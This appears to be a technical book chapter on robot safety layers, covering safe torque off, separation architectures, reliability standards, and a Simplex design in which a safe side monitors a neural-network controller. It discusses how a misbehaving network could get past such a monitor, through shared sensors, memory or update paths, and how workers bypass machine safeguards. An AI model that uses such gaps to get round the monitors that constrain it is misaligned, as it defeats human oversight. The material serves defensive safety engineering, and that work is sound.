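A *watchdog* is a timer that stops the machine unless a processor resets it at regular intervals, so the machine stops if the processor freezes. A simple watchdog can miss a program that is stuck in a loop but still sends resets, so designers can also check that the program completes its steps in the right order. In the earlier example of a person walking towards the arm, a watchdog timeout of 20 milliseconds would add about 5 centimetres to the separation distance.

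The stop signal then reaches the drive. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, a drive manufacturer's manual, describes an arrangement in which an external safety controller sends the drive a 24-volt signal over two channels. Switching the signal off triggers *safe torque off*, which removes the energy that turns the motor.

Safe torque off blocks the signals that a modern drive needs to turn its motor. The drive converts mains electricity into direct current, and six power transistors switch that current between the motor's windings in a rapidly changing pattern, creating a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. A microprocessor generates the pattern and often sends it to the transistors through optocouplers, small components that carry a signal as light across an electrical gap. If the layer cuts the power to the optocouplers, the pattern can't reach the transistors, even if the microprocessor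 keeps sending it.

Some drives provide two independent ways of doing this by putting the upper three transistors on one shut-off path and the lower three on the other. Current has to flow through at least one transistor in each group to turn the motor, so either path alone can stop it. By contrast, a stop command that goes only through the drive's ordinary microprocessor can reach performance level b at best, according to Werner and colleagues.

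| Point in the chain | Fault | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Its cable breaks | One processor loses its reading, and the arm stops |
| Encoders | They report different speeds | The processors' results disagree, and the arm stops |
| Safety processor | It freezes | The watchdog runs out, and the other processor detects missing data |
| Line to the drive | The wire breaks | The 24-volt signal disappears, and safe torque off begins |
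| Line to the drive | It touches another live wire | This line can't signal a stop, but the other one still can |
| Drive's microprocessor | It keeps commanding movement | The blocked pattern doesn't reach the transistors |

The line that touches a live wire is the most troublesome of these faults, because the arm works and stops normally until the other line fails as well. The layer therefore has to test each path. For paths that it can't test without interrupting the machine's work, a test once a year is enough at performance level d under the drive standard IEC 61800-5-2. Level e requires one every three months or every day, depending on the design. If a test is overdue, the machine must not run.

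With safe torque off, the arm still needs its spring brakes to stop and hold it. Two simultaneous faults in the power transistors can also make the motor jerk by up to half a turn. With gears that reduce the motor's rotation by a factor of 100, the joint would turn 1.8 degrees and the end of a half-metre arm would move about 1.6 centimetres. That movement rarely matters for a person standing nearby, but it could injure someone whose fingers are inside the gripper.

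The main weakness of a gentler stop is the delay before the power goes off. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 metre per second and a timer gives the drive half a second to slow it down. If a faulty drive instead accelerated the arm at 2 metres per second squared, the arm would travel 75 centimetres and reach 2 metres per second before the timer cut the power. Werner and colleagues recommend a version that monitors the braking and triggers safe torque off as soon as the motor stops slowing as expected. They call it essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose. Designers of fast robot arms should use it too.

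### Degrees of separation

Designers can separate the layer from the main program to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What the two sides still share | Rules it can enforce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stop | Only the arm itself | A fixed limit on position | Someone has to move it when the task changes |
| Hard-wired relays | Often a power supply | Combinations of on/off signals | More wiring for every rule |
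| Programmable safety controller | Often a power supply and a network | Calculations with speeds, distances and times | A second computer and trained engineers |
| Separate safety chip | Usually a circuit board and its power supply | Similar calculations | Circuit design and certification |
| Partition on a shared computer | The chip, its power and its memory | Complex calculations, including the analysis of laser scans | Specialist software and less computing power for each side |

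A mechanical stop is a block of steel that a joint hits at the end of its permitted range. No program can change it, but it has to be strong enough to absorb the arm's energy. A stop that keeps an arm from reaching over a walkway does so even when the walkway is empty.

Relays allow more flexible rules. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet closes. If a gate switch, an emergency-stop button and a pressure mat are wired in series with the electromagnet, opening any of them cuts the current, and the relay disconnects the motor. The wiring sets the rule, and the circuit has no memory to overwrite and no network connection to receive new instructions, so somebody has to open the cabinet and move a wire to change the rule.

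The most dangerous fault in a relay is a contact that welds shut and keeps the motor connected. Safety relays guard against this with a rigid link between their contacts. If the motor contact sticks, the link holds a second contact open, and the circuit blocks the next start. A second relay in series still cuts the current to the motor when the first one sticks.

Relays can enforce the Kuka robot's rule, which locks a folded arm when the platform is driving fast, if one switch detects the folded arm and another detects the high speed. They can't easily enforce v² ≤ 2ad, because that requires multiplying and comparing measurements that change continuously. Engineers could approximate it with several fixed zones, each with its own speed limit, but every zone adds switches and wires, and each limit has to be the strictest that the formula gives anywhere in that zone.

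A programmable safety controller can do the arithmetic. It is a separate industrial computer, usually with two processors that check each other. Because it runs software, somebody can change its rules without rewiring it. This is convenient when the production line changes, but it also creates a new way to alter the layer. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, advises designers to specify from the start how they will protect safety settings from unauthorised changes.

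Using two ordinary industrial controllers doesn't guarantee separation. IFA warns that an overvoltage in a shared power supply can disable both, even if they are different types. Such common-cause failures can outweigh the benefit of the second controller.

Robot manufacturers can save space by moving the safety channels into the robot's own controller. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes three layouts. Both channels can have their own chips, one can move into a main processor, or both can move into the robot's computing and communications processors. The last layout needs no additional chip and can still satisfy the rule that no single fault may disable the safety function, but both channels then share chips with ordinary robot software. Texas Instruments sells such processors, so it has an interest in promoting integration.

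A monitor inside the drive can also respond sooner than an external device, which may take too long to stop a motor that accelerates very quickly. Werner and colleagues add that a switch on the mains supply wears out under the surge of current at every restart, and that the drive has to recharge before it can move again.

For most robots, it is sensible to enforce each rule with the simplest device that can do so. A factory arm might have steel stops to keep it away from a walkway, relays for the gate and emergency stop, and a safety controller for the separation distance. The stops and relays would then still work if the controller's software had a fault.

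### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

Small mobile robots may not have the space or battery power for a second computer. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a neural network and its safety layer on a single chip. They separated the two with a *hypervisor*, a program that divides a computer into virtual machines and controls which hardware each can use. Their hypervisor, CLARE, runs directly on the chip, beneath the operating systems. Some of the team work for the company that sells CLARE.

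The neural network runs under Linux, separate from the safe side, which contains the monitor, the backup controller and the connection to the motors. The network can't command the motors directly and can only write proposed commands to shared memory, where the safe side reads them and accepts or rejects them. The safe side also checks that the proposals are recent, which works like a watchdog: if the network freezes, the backup controller takes over.

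The team first tried the design on a pendulum that balances upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. The safe side ran on one of the chip's four main processor cores, with a small operating system built for precise timing. It calculated in advance a region from which a simple backup controller could rebalance the pole, and took over whenever the pole left that region. To avoid switching rapidly back and forth, it returned control to the network only when the pole was much closer to upright. In the experiment the team reports, the network failed to keep the pole balanced after a strong push, and the backup recovered it.

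The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98, so a slightly slower network would sometimes miss the deadline. That would interrupt the network's work, but the pendulum would still have a controller because the backup doesn't have to wait for the network.

The monitor checked only the pole's current state, not where the next command would take it. The same shortcut would let the cart in the earlier example hit the wall. Nesti and colleagues recognise the problem, but they had little computing time to spare and had deliberately chosen a region smaller than the true recoverable set. The pole never escaped in their tests. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a layer that protects people should include it.

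The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ten times a second. As the rover approached one, the safe side limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The team tested the system in three ways:

- They drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. It slowed in stages and stopped before hitting the wall.
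- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The safe side ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe side reduced the speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop.

Passing a message from one side to the other and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials, so the separation caused almost no delay. But the safe side needed two processor cores, and the team had to divide the network and USB ports between the two sides by trial and error.

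These results show that a shared computer can keep a misbehaving network away from the motors. They are weaker evidence that it can stop a determined attacker, because the simulated attack sent bad commands through the normal channel and never tried to break through the hypervisor. The rover's safe side also ran Linux and ROS 2, a popular collection of robot software. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, and although the rover used only part of it, nobody could test that side as completely as Anderson required. The pendulum's small operating system is the better model for this reason.

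The layer's protection at the rover's sides also depended on a speed limit inside the main controller, and the hypervisor couldn't remove that dependency. The corridor was only two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused constant false trips, and the team made them smaller. They considered this safe because the network could never command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover didn't hit a wall, a designer should set the zones for the fastest speed the motors can reach.

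### When both sides share a sensor

Two separate computers can still make the same mistake if they get their information from the same source. If low sun blinds a robot's only camera, neither the main controller nor the layer can detect a person in front of the robot. The robot will still drive on, even if the layer has its own processor, power supply and brakes.

Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of the rover's safety decisions because lighting affects cameras and distances are harder to measure with them. But the safety layer and the neural network both got their distances from the laser scanner, and the network used the camera only to find a printed code at the end of the course. Lasers can pass through clean glass, so both the network and the safety layer could miss a glass door. An ultrasonic sensor or a bumper would give the layer another way to detect it.

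Sharing a sensor is less dangerous if the layer can detect the sensor's failure. The layer will stop the robot if a scanner sends no data, but not if a dirty window makes the scanner report an empty room. If the layer and the main program must share a sensor, the layer should read it directly and pass a copy of the data to the main program, as the rover's safe side did. The main program then can't alter or delay the measurements the layer uses, although both will still miss whatever the sensor misses.

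### Letting the two sides exchange information

Strict separation can make a safety layer intervene unnecessarily. A laser-based monitor in a car may detect a parked van but be unable to identify which lane it is in, so the car may brake for a van that isn't in its way. A learned program can usually recognise the lanes, but safety standards keep such unverified information out of the safety layer.

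In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Lui Sha, who worked on the original Simplex, look for a way to use it safely. Their safety layer uses a simple geometric method to find obstacles in laser data. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the layer would detect any obstacle at least half a metre high from 20 metres away. The car has to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

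Information passes in both directions between the layer and the learned planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the layer sends it the locations of the obstacles and requests another plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the layer brakes. Sending information from the layer to the planner is easy to justify, because the layer still checks every plan and never relies on the planner being correct.

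The other direction is riskier. The layer uses the learned program's lane markings to decide whether to brake for an obstacle, ease off the accelerator or ignore it. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers failures of the learned obstacle detector alone, if the borrowed information meets certain conditions:

- The layer may use a learned function only if it neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies under this definition.
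- It may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one error could then mislead both the detector and the layer that is supposed to catch its mistakes.
- It may not use anything that depends on the obstacle detector's output. The proof doesn't cover the feedback loop this would create.

The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, although it still holds if they are moving away.

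The team tested lane sharing in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement, and made the learned program miss an obstacle every time. The learned program alone hit an obstacle in the car's own lane in all ten runs, while neither version of the safety layer allowed a collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the older layer without lane information let the car finish only 10% of its runs, because it kept braking unnecessarily. With lane information, the car finished 70%, again without a collision. In a separate test of the warnings to the planner, in a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane. The team hasn't yet tested lane sharing and the warnings together in one car.

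The gain in usefulness is large, but the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. Even if the ten runs were random samples of real driving, the absence of collisions would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 26% of such runs would end in one.

The proof doesn't cover lane detection and obstacle detection failing at the same time. Suppose a lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing an accident, a missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing catches it, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. If both detectors fail, the risk of an accident is 92% with no layer, 56% with the layer that uses lane information, and 20% with the strictly separate one. The additional risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues call it, only if lane errors rarely mislead the layer. If the chance of that were 5% instead of 50%, the 56% risk would fall to about 24%.

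Such double failures are plausible because both detectors use the same camera images and laser scans. Their outputs don't depend on each other, which satisfies the definition of independence, but fog could affect both. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is weak because engineers can test brakes far more completely than a neural network.

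For a robot near people, a stricter rule is usually better, under which learned information can make the layer more cautious but never less. The layer can lower the speed limit if a camera model recognises a child, but it ignores a report from the model that the room is empty and relies on its own scanner. At worst, a faulty model then causes false trips. A designer who wants the efficiency of *Synergistic Simplex* has to show that the learned information is reliable enough to relax a limit.

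### Finding hidden links

A diagram can show two separate boxes even though one cable feeds both. These questions help find such links, and engineers can answer many of them by unplugging or disturbing parts of a robot while everyone stands clear.

- **Power:** Does one supply feed both sides? A power cut should stop the robot safely, but too high a voltage could damage both controllers at once.
- **Clock:** Does the watchdog have its own clock? If it counts the ticks of the processor it supervises, a stopped clock freezes both.
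- **Memory:** Can the main program write anywhere in the memory that the layer uses for its program, limits or measurements? Can it slow the layer down by keeping the shared memory busy?
- **Sensors:** Would the same dirt, fog, glass or broken cable blind both sides? Does any measurement pass through the main program before it reaches the layer?
- **Network:** Does the stop signal travel over the same network as ordinary data? The robot should stop if someone unplugs the cable or the main program floods it with messages.
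- **Update path:** Can a routine update to the main program also replace the layer's software, or the hypervisor that separates them?
- **Configuration:** Who can change the speed limits, safety zones and list of active sensors? Does the layer rely on any limit that is set in the main program, as the rover did?

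## Calculating how often the layer will fail

Even a layer that the main program can't reach will sometimes fail, because relays weld shut, chips burn out and engineers make mistakes. For parts that break at random, engineers can use data about each part to estimate the PFH, the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. Design mistakes don't follow such statistics and need a different kind of argument.

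### Grades of reliability

Besides the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849-1, engineers use the *safety integrity level* (SIL), which comes from related standards such as IEC 61508 and its machinery version, IEC 62061. Both scales divide the PFH into bands. The last column below shows the most failures each band allows in a year among 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts a day.

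| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Most failures a year in 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.4 |

The designer chooses the level based on the hazard. A function needs a higher level if the injury would be severe, if people are often exposed, or if they couldn't get out of the way.

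The rate applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the brake. If a failure in any one device can defeat the function, the total rate is the sum of the devices' rates. Suppose the bench arm's scanner fails dangerously at a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, its safety controller at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the drive's shut-off and brake at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which falls in level d even though two of the three devices are good enough for level e. A flawless controller would lower the total only to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the designer should improve the drive first.

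### What goes into the number

An ISO 13849-1 calculation has four main ingredients. The first is the architecture, which the standard divides into five categories.

| Category | Arrangement | Effect of a dangerous fault | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Disables the function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | Disables the function, but is less likely | c |
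| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Disables the function until a test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Two channels | One fault leaves the function working, but several undetected faults can disable it | e |
| 4 | Two channels with very thorough fault detection | Even several accumulated faults leave it working | e |

The second input is component life, which the standard expresses as the mean time to dangerous failure. Manufacturers rate relays by the number of operations after which 10% have failed dangerously. If a relay is rated at a million operations and switches 40,000 times a year, 10% of such relays fail dangerously within 25 years, and the standard's formula gives a mean time of 250 years. This means that among 250 relays still within their service life, about one a year fails dangerously, not that any relay will last 250 years.

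The failure rates of the parts within a channel also add up. If the sensor is rated at one dangerous failure per 100 years, the processor at one per 200 and the relay at one per 250, the channel averages 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/250 = 0.019 dangerous failures a year, or about one every 53 years.

The third input is the share of dangerous faults that automatic tests detect in time to stop the robot. Engineers estimate it by listing the ways each part can fail and judging whether a test would catch each one. If the tests catch 90%, a tenth of the channel's dangerous faults stay hidden.

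The last factor is resistance to common-cause failure, which the standard scores out of 100 using a checklist. For example, a design earns 20 points if its channels use different technologies, and more for separating the wiring and protecting it from interference. Designs in categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65 points.

The calculation covers only random hardware faults, so both families of standards also require measures against design mistakes, such as reviews and planned software tests. These measures don't change the PFH.

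### What ISO 10218 now requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required redundancy for almost all of a robot's safety functions. Each had to reach either PL d with category 3, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*).

The 2025 edition keeps those two options for ordinary robots and adds a third. A function can now reach PL d or SIL 2 without redundancy if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. This threshold applies only to functions without a second channel, so a category 3 design at PL d can still have a PFH of up to 10⁻⁶. The manufacturer KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) listed the same three options before the edition came out.

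The threshold's odd-looking value came out of years of debate, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article written by a committee member and supplied by the chipmaker Analog Devices. The committee wanted a single channel to perform at least as well as traditional two-channel designs. Under ISO 13849-1, a category 2 channel reaches the threshold with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and 90% fault detection. The channel with a mean time of 53 years falls short, but replacing its sensor with one rated at 150 years would raise the channel's mean time to 64 years.

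The case for this change is that a second channel doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. The old rule accepted two channels that detected only 60% of faults. By the article's calculation, such a design needs a mean time of 43 years per channel to match the new threshold. Its author also argues that in complex electronics, design mistakes are a bigger concern than random faults. The change could help Analog Devices sell more chips, but both points are sound.

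A single channel's calculated failure rate depends heavily on the estimated share of dangerous faults that its tests detect. With a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years, these faults occur at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the tests catch 80% of them instead of 90%, twice as many stay hidden, and each hidden fault disables the safety function. With two channels, the other one can still stop the arm. A designer without good evidence for the 90% should keep the second channel when people work nearby.

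Very weak robots, known as Class I, need only PL b or SIL 1 for their safety functions. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a force of at most 50 newtons, which Ferraro and colleagues report is below the pain threshold for every part of the body tested. These limits have to come from the machine itself and not from its software or safety functions, which is much the same logic as the worst-command test. But someone can still fit such a robot with a dangerous tool. If a stop depends on a PL b robot and a PL d scanner in the same chain, the robot accounts for most of the total failure rate, and the integrator may need a separate shut-off for the tool.

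Part 2 of the standard covers complete installations. Its annex lists safety functions and gives each a default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. An emergency stop needs PL c, while a protective stop, such as one that a scanner triggers, needs PL d. The emergency stop has the lower level because it is a last resort that relies on a person to press a button. Designers can depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

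Part 1 of the new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* by Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee. The failure rates of these functions can't simply be added, because many of the functions share the same processor and drives, so one fault can disable several at once.

On 7 September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the standard limited legal force in Europe by adding both parts to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. Authorities must presume that a robot built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers can still show compliance another way, and the 2011 editions remain on the list. The whole list expires on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The standard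 needs a separate listing to carry the same presumption under the regulation.

### From failures to injuries

At the threshold of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a robot that works 4,000 hours a year averages about 0.0018 dangerous failures of that function a year. A fleet of 1,000 such robots averages about 1.8 a year.

A failure in the safety layer can injure someone only if the layer is needed while it is broken. If a scanner's stop signal fails on Monday and a technician finds the fault on Tuesday, nobody gets hurt unless the arm should have stopped in between. The number of missed stops therefore depends on how often the arm needs to stop and how soon someone finds the fault.

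| How often each robot needs the stop | Missed stops a year in 1,000 robots, tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Once a year | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Once in ten years | 0.09 | 0.007 |

In the first row, a person needs the stop soon after it fails, so even a monthly test usually comes too late. The table assumes that someone notices the first missed stop and takes the robot out of service. In the other rows, a yearly test leaves a fault in place for 2,000 working hours on average, and a monthly test leaves it there for about 170.

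A robot with a careful main program belongs lower in the table. If the program normally slows the arm near people, the layer has to act only when the program makes a mistake. A missed stop doesn't always cause an injury, because the person may step back in time.

### Two channels and their shared failures

Suppose the arm has two channels, either of which can stop it. Each fails dangerously once per million hours on average, and a test every 1,000 hours finds any fault. If 2% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, the layer can fail either from such a cause or because both channels fail separately between tests.

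| How both channels fail | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One cause disables both | 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One fails, and the other fails before the next test | 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 500 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

In the second row, one channel or the other fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fault lasts an average of 500 hours until the next test, and the remaining channel has a 500 × 10⁻⁶ chance of failing in that time. The result is slightly too high because it counts all failures as separate, but the difference is negligible.

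Shared failures are 20 times as common as coincidental ones, although they make up only 2% of each channel's failures. The two rates add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. With two channels, the layer is about 50 times as reliable as with one, but it would be 1,000 times as reliable if there were no shared failures.

Most of the obvious improvements hardly help:

| Change to the design | Total rate per hour |
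|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Test every 100 hours instead of every 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Add a third channel that the shared causes also disable | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reduce shared failures from 2% to 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Let shared failures rise to 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Frequent tests matter more for parts that fail often or go unchecked for years. In this example, coincidental failures would become as common as shared ones if the tests were 20,000 hours apart, which is five years at 4,000 hours a year.

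The least certain number is the 2% share of failures that affect both channels at once. ISO 13849-1 assumes this share for designs that score at least 65 points on its checklist, but a checklist can't measure how often a particular robot's channels will fail together. If the true share were 10%, the same hardware would narrowly miss the limit for level e. Looking for shared power supplies, clocks and sensors is therefore a better use of time than adding a third channel.

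### Programs that fail together

Software doesn't wear out, but a bug causes the same failure every time the same input arrives. If both channels run the same program, the second processor gives no protection against its bugs. Separately written programs don't share every bug, but they still tend to fail together, as explained in the earlier discussion of majority voting.

The best-known evidence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After passing 200 test cases, the programs processed a million random inputs, and the researchers compared the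 outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This bug made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one shared failure would have been under 1%.

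The results started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of this way of programming, and several former students argued that the experiment had tested "classroom programmers" and a casual process. They also objected that the acceptance test was too small and the task too simple. They had found few identical faults in their own six-version study. They believed that stricter development methods would have removed most of the bugs that Knight and Leveson found.

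Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The six-version study had counted identical faults instead of measuring how often programs failed on the same input, so it could miss cases where different faults made programs fail together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, studied 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent.

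Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence. Their critics may have been right that better methods reduce shared bugs, but nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment. Both sides could agree that several versions are often better than one. In the 1986 experiment, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million.

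One of the criticisms matters more for robots than for the experiment. Mark Joseph, another former student, pointed out that programs which fail in different ways don't produce a wrong majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is true of an interceptor, but a bench arm can stop whenever its programs disagree. Swedish railway engineers used this approach around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs gave different results. With this approach, the danger is that both programs wrongly let the arm continue.

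AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

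Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the benefit varied greatly between groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the others failed on an average of about 416 of the 429 inputs. Voting hardly helped these other groups, probably because at least two of their programs had misread the specification in the same way. A designer can't tell in advance which kind of group a robot has. Using different models and languages is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates.

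Multiplying the failure probabilities of the main program and the layer assumes that the two fail independently. Experiments cannot justify that assumption at the very low failure rates required for dangerous machines. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that demonstrating independence in this range is as impractical as demonstrating a very low failure rate.

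### A monitor that may be perfect

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a way around this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They pair a complex channel with one simple enough that it may have no design faults. Engineers then estimate the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation, rather than how often it fails.

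Let p be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, an occasion when it has to prevent harm. Let q be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the two can't fail together. If it is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails every time the complex channel does. So

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q

This multiplication doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. Multiplying two failure rates is risky because an unusual situation can make both channels more likely to fail together. But whether a design is perfect is already settled before the situation arises, so the situation can't affect it.

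The bench arm's main controller might fail to slow the arm on one in 1,000 occasions when a worker leans in. After checking the monitor's logic, engineers might be 99% confident that it is perfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 per occasion.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The rule itself is right. A monitor can enforce a separation distance perfectly and still fail to protect someone who runs, if the designer assumed that people walk.
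- The hardware works. Engineers calculate the rate of broken wires and burnt-out chips separately, as a PFH.
- The estimate of p comes from situations like those the robot will meet, and the engineers have good reasons for their value of q.
- No single mistake invalidates both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding the probability of such a mistake. If it is one in 100,000, the limit in the example doubles.

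Even when these assumptions hold, if a worker leans in once an hour, the rate of joint failures could be as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times the maximum allowed for level e. To reach that level, the engineers would need to be 99.99% confident in the monitor or have a main controller that fails 100 times less often. The true rate may be much lower, since an imperfect monitor rarely fails in the same situations where the main controller fails.

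The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across a fleet. A thousand arms with the same monitor might face four million such occasions a year. The limit is then an average of 40 joint failures a year, but there is a 99% chance of none from this cause and a 1% chance of up to 4,000. Since either every arm has the fault or none does, the manufacturer should stop the whole fleet when the first joint failure occurs.

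This argument works better for a simple monitor because nobody can credibly claim that a complicated one is perfect. Engineers can test every input of a monitor that only compares a distance with a speed. A neural network that judges camera images may fail only rarely, but it almost certainly fails on some image, so q is close to 1 and the monitor barely lowers the failure rate that the formula gives. The designer would have to multiply failure rates instead, which is hard to defend given Knight and Leveson's results. Perfection is at least plausible for small programs. Six of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no known faults after a million tests, and students had written them without the proofs or independent reviews that a safety product would get.

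Designers can also use the two calculations to decide where to put their effort. In the two-channel example, the hardware fails at a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a fault lasts 500 hours on average until the next test, so the chance that a hardware fault has disabled the layer at any given moment is about one in 100,000. The 1% chance of a fault in the monitor's logic is about 1,000 times larger. Once the hardware is this reliable, engineers can reduce the risk more by checking the logic than by improving the hardware further.

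## How safety layers are defeated in practice

A safety layer's calculated failure rate applies only while the layer is fully connected. In many factories, people disconnect parts of the layer, usually because it gets in the way of their work. Developers sometimes switch a layer off for a test, and attackers have tried to reprogram one over a network. A layer can also cause an accident by acting on a false reading.

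### The people beside the machine

German accident insurers had long suspected that workers often disable the protective devices on machines, but they had no reliable figures and didn't know the reasons. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated both questions for HVBG, the insurers' federation at the time, in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. In a short questionnaire, 940 safety experts, mainly inspectors and safety engineers, estimated how common bypassing was. When inspectors found a bypassed device in a metalworking company, they filled in a longer questionnaire and asked the operator to contribute, which produced 202 detailed cases.

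*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports experts' estimates that 14% of protective devices are bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety articles often quote the total, 37%. This figure is an average of opinions, since nobody counted the devices, and it applies to metalworking. An announcement by the federation behind the report, on the website of its successor DGUV, applied the 37% to all stationary industrial machines rather than to devices. The two shares can differ widely. If every machine had three devices and people bypassed 37% of them at random, about 75% of machines would have at least one bypassed device.

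The detailed cases pointed to poor machine design more than to reckless workers. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without bypassing a safeguard. On others, the guard hid the process that the operator needed to watch, or took up working space. Bypassing also made the work faster and rarely had consequences for the person who did it. Operators rated the added danger considerably lower than inspectors did. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports the same problem on newer machines and attributes it to a lack of safe ways to set machines up and find faults.

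IFA ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* breaks this down into 17.2% bypassed only for particular tasks and 10% bypassed permanently. A permanent bypass is more dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it.

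The fall from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show that bypassing has become rarer, because the older figure is a share of devices in one industry and the newer one is a share of machines in many. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the new estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, and they may be right. IFA also recruited respondents at safety trade fairs and through social media, so people with a strong interest in the subject are probably over-represented.

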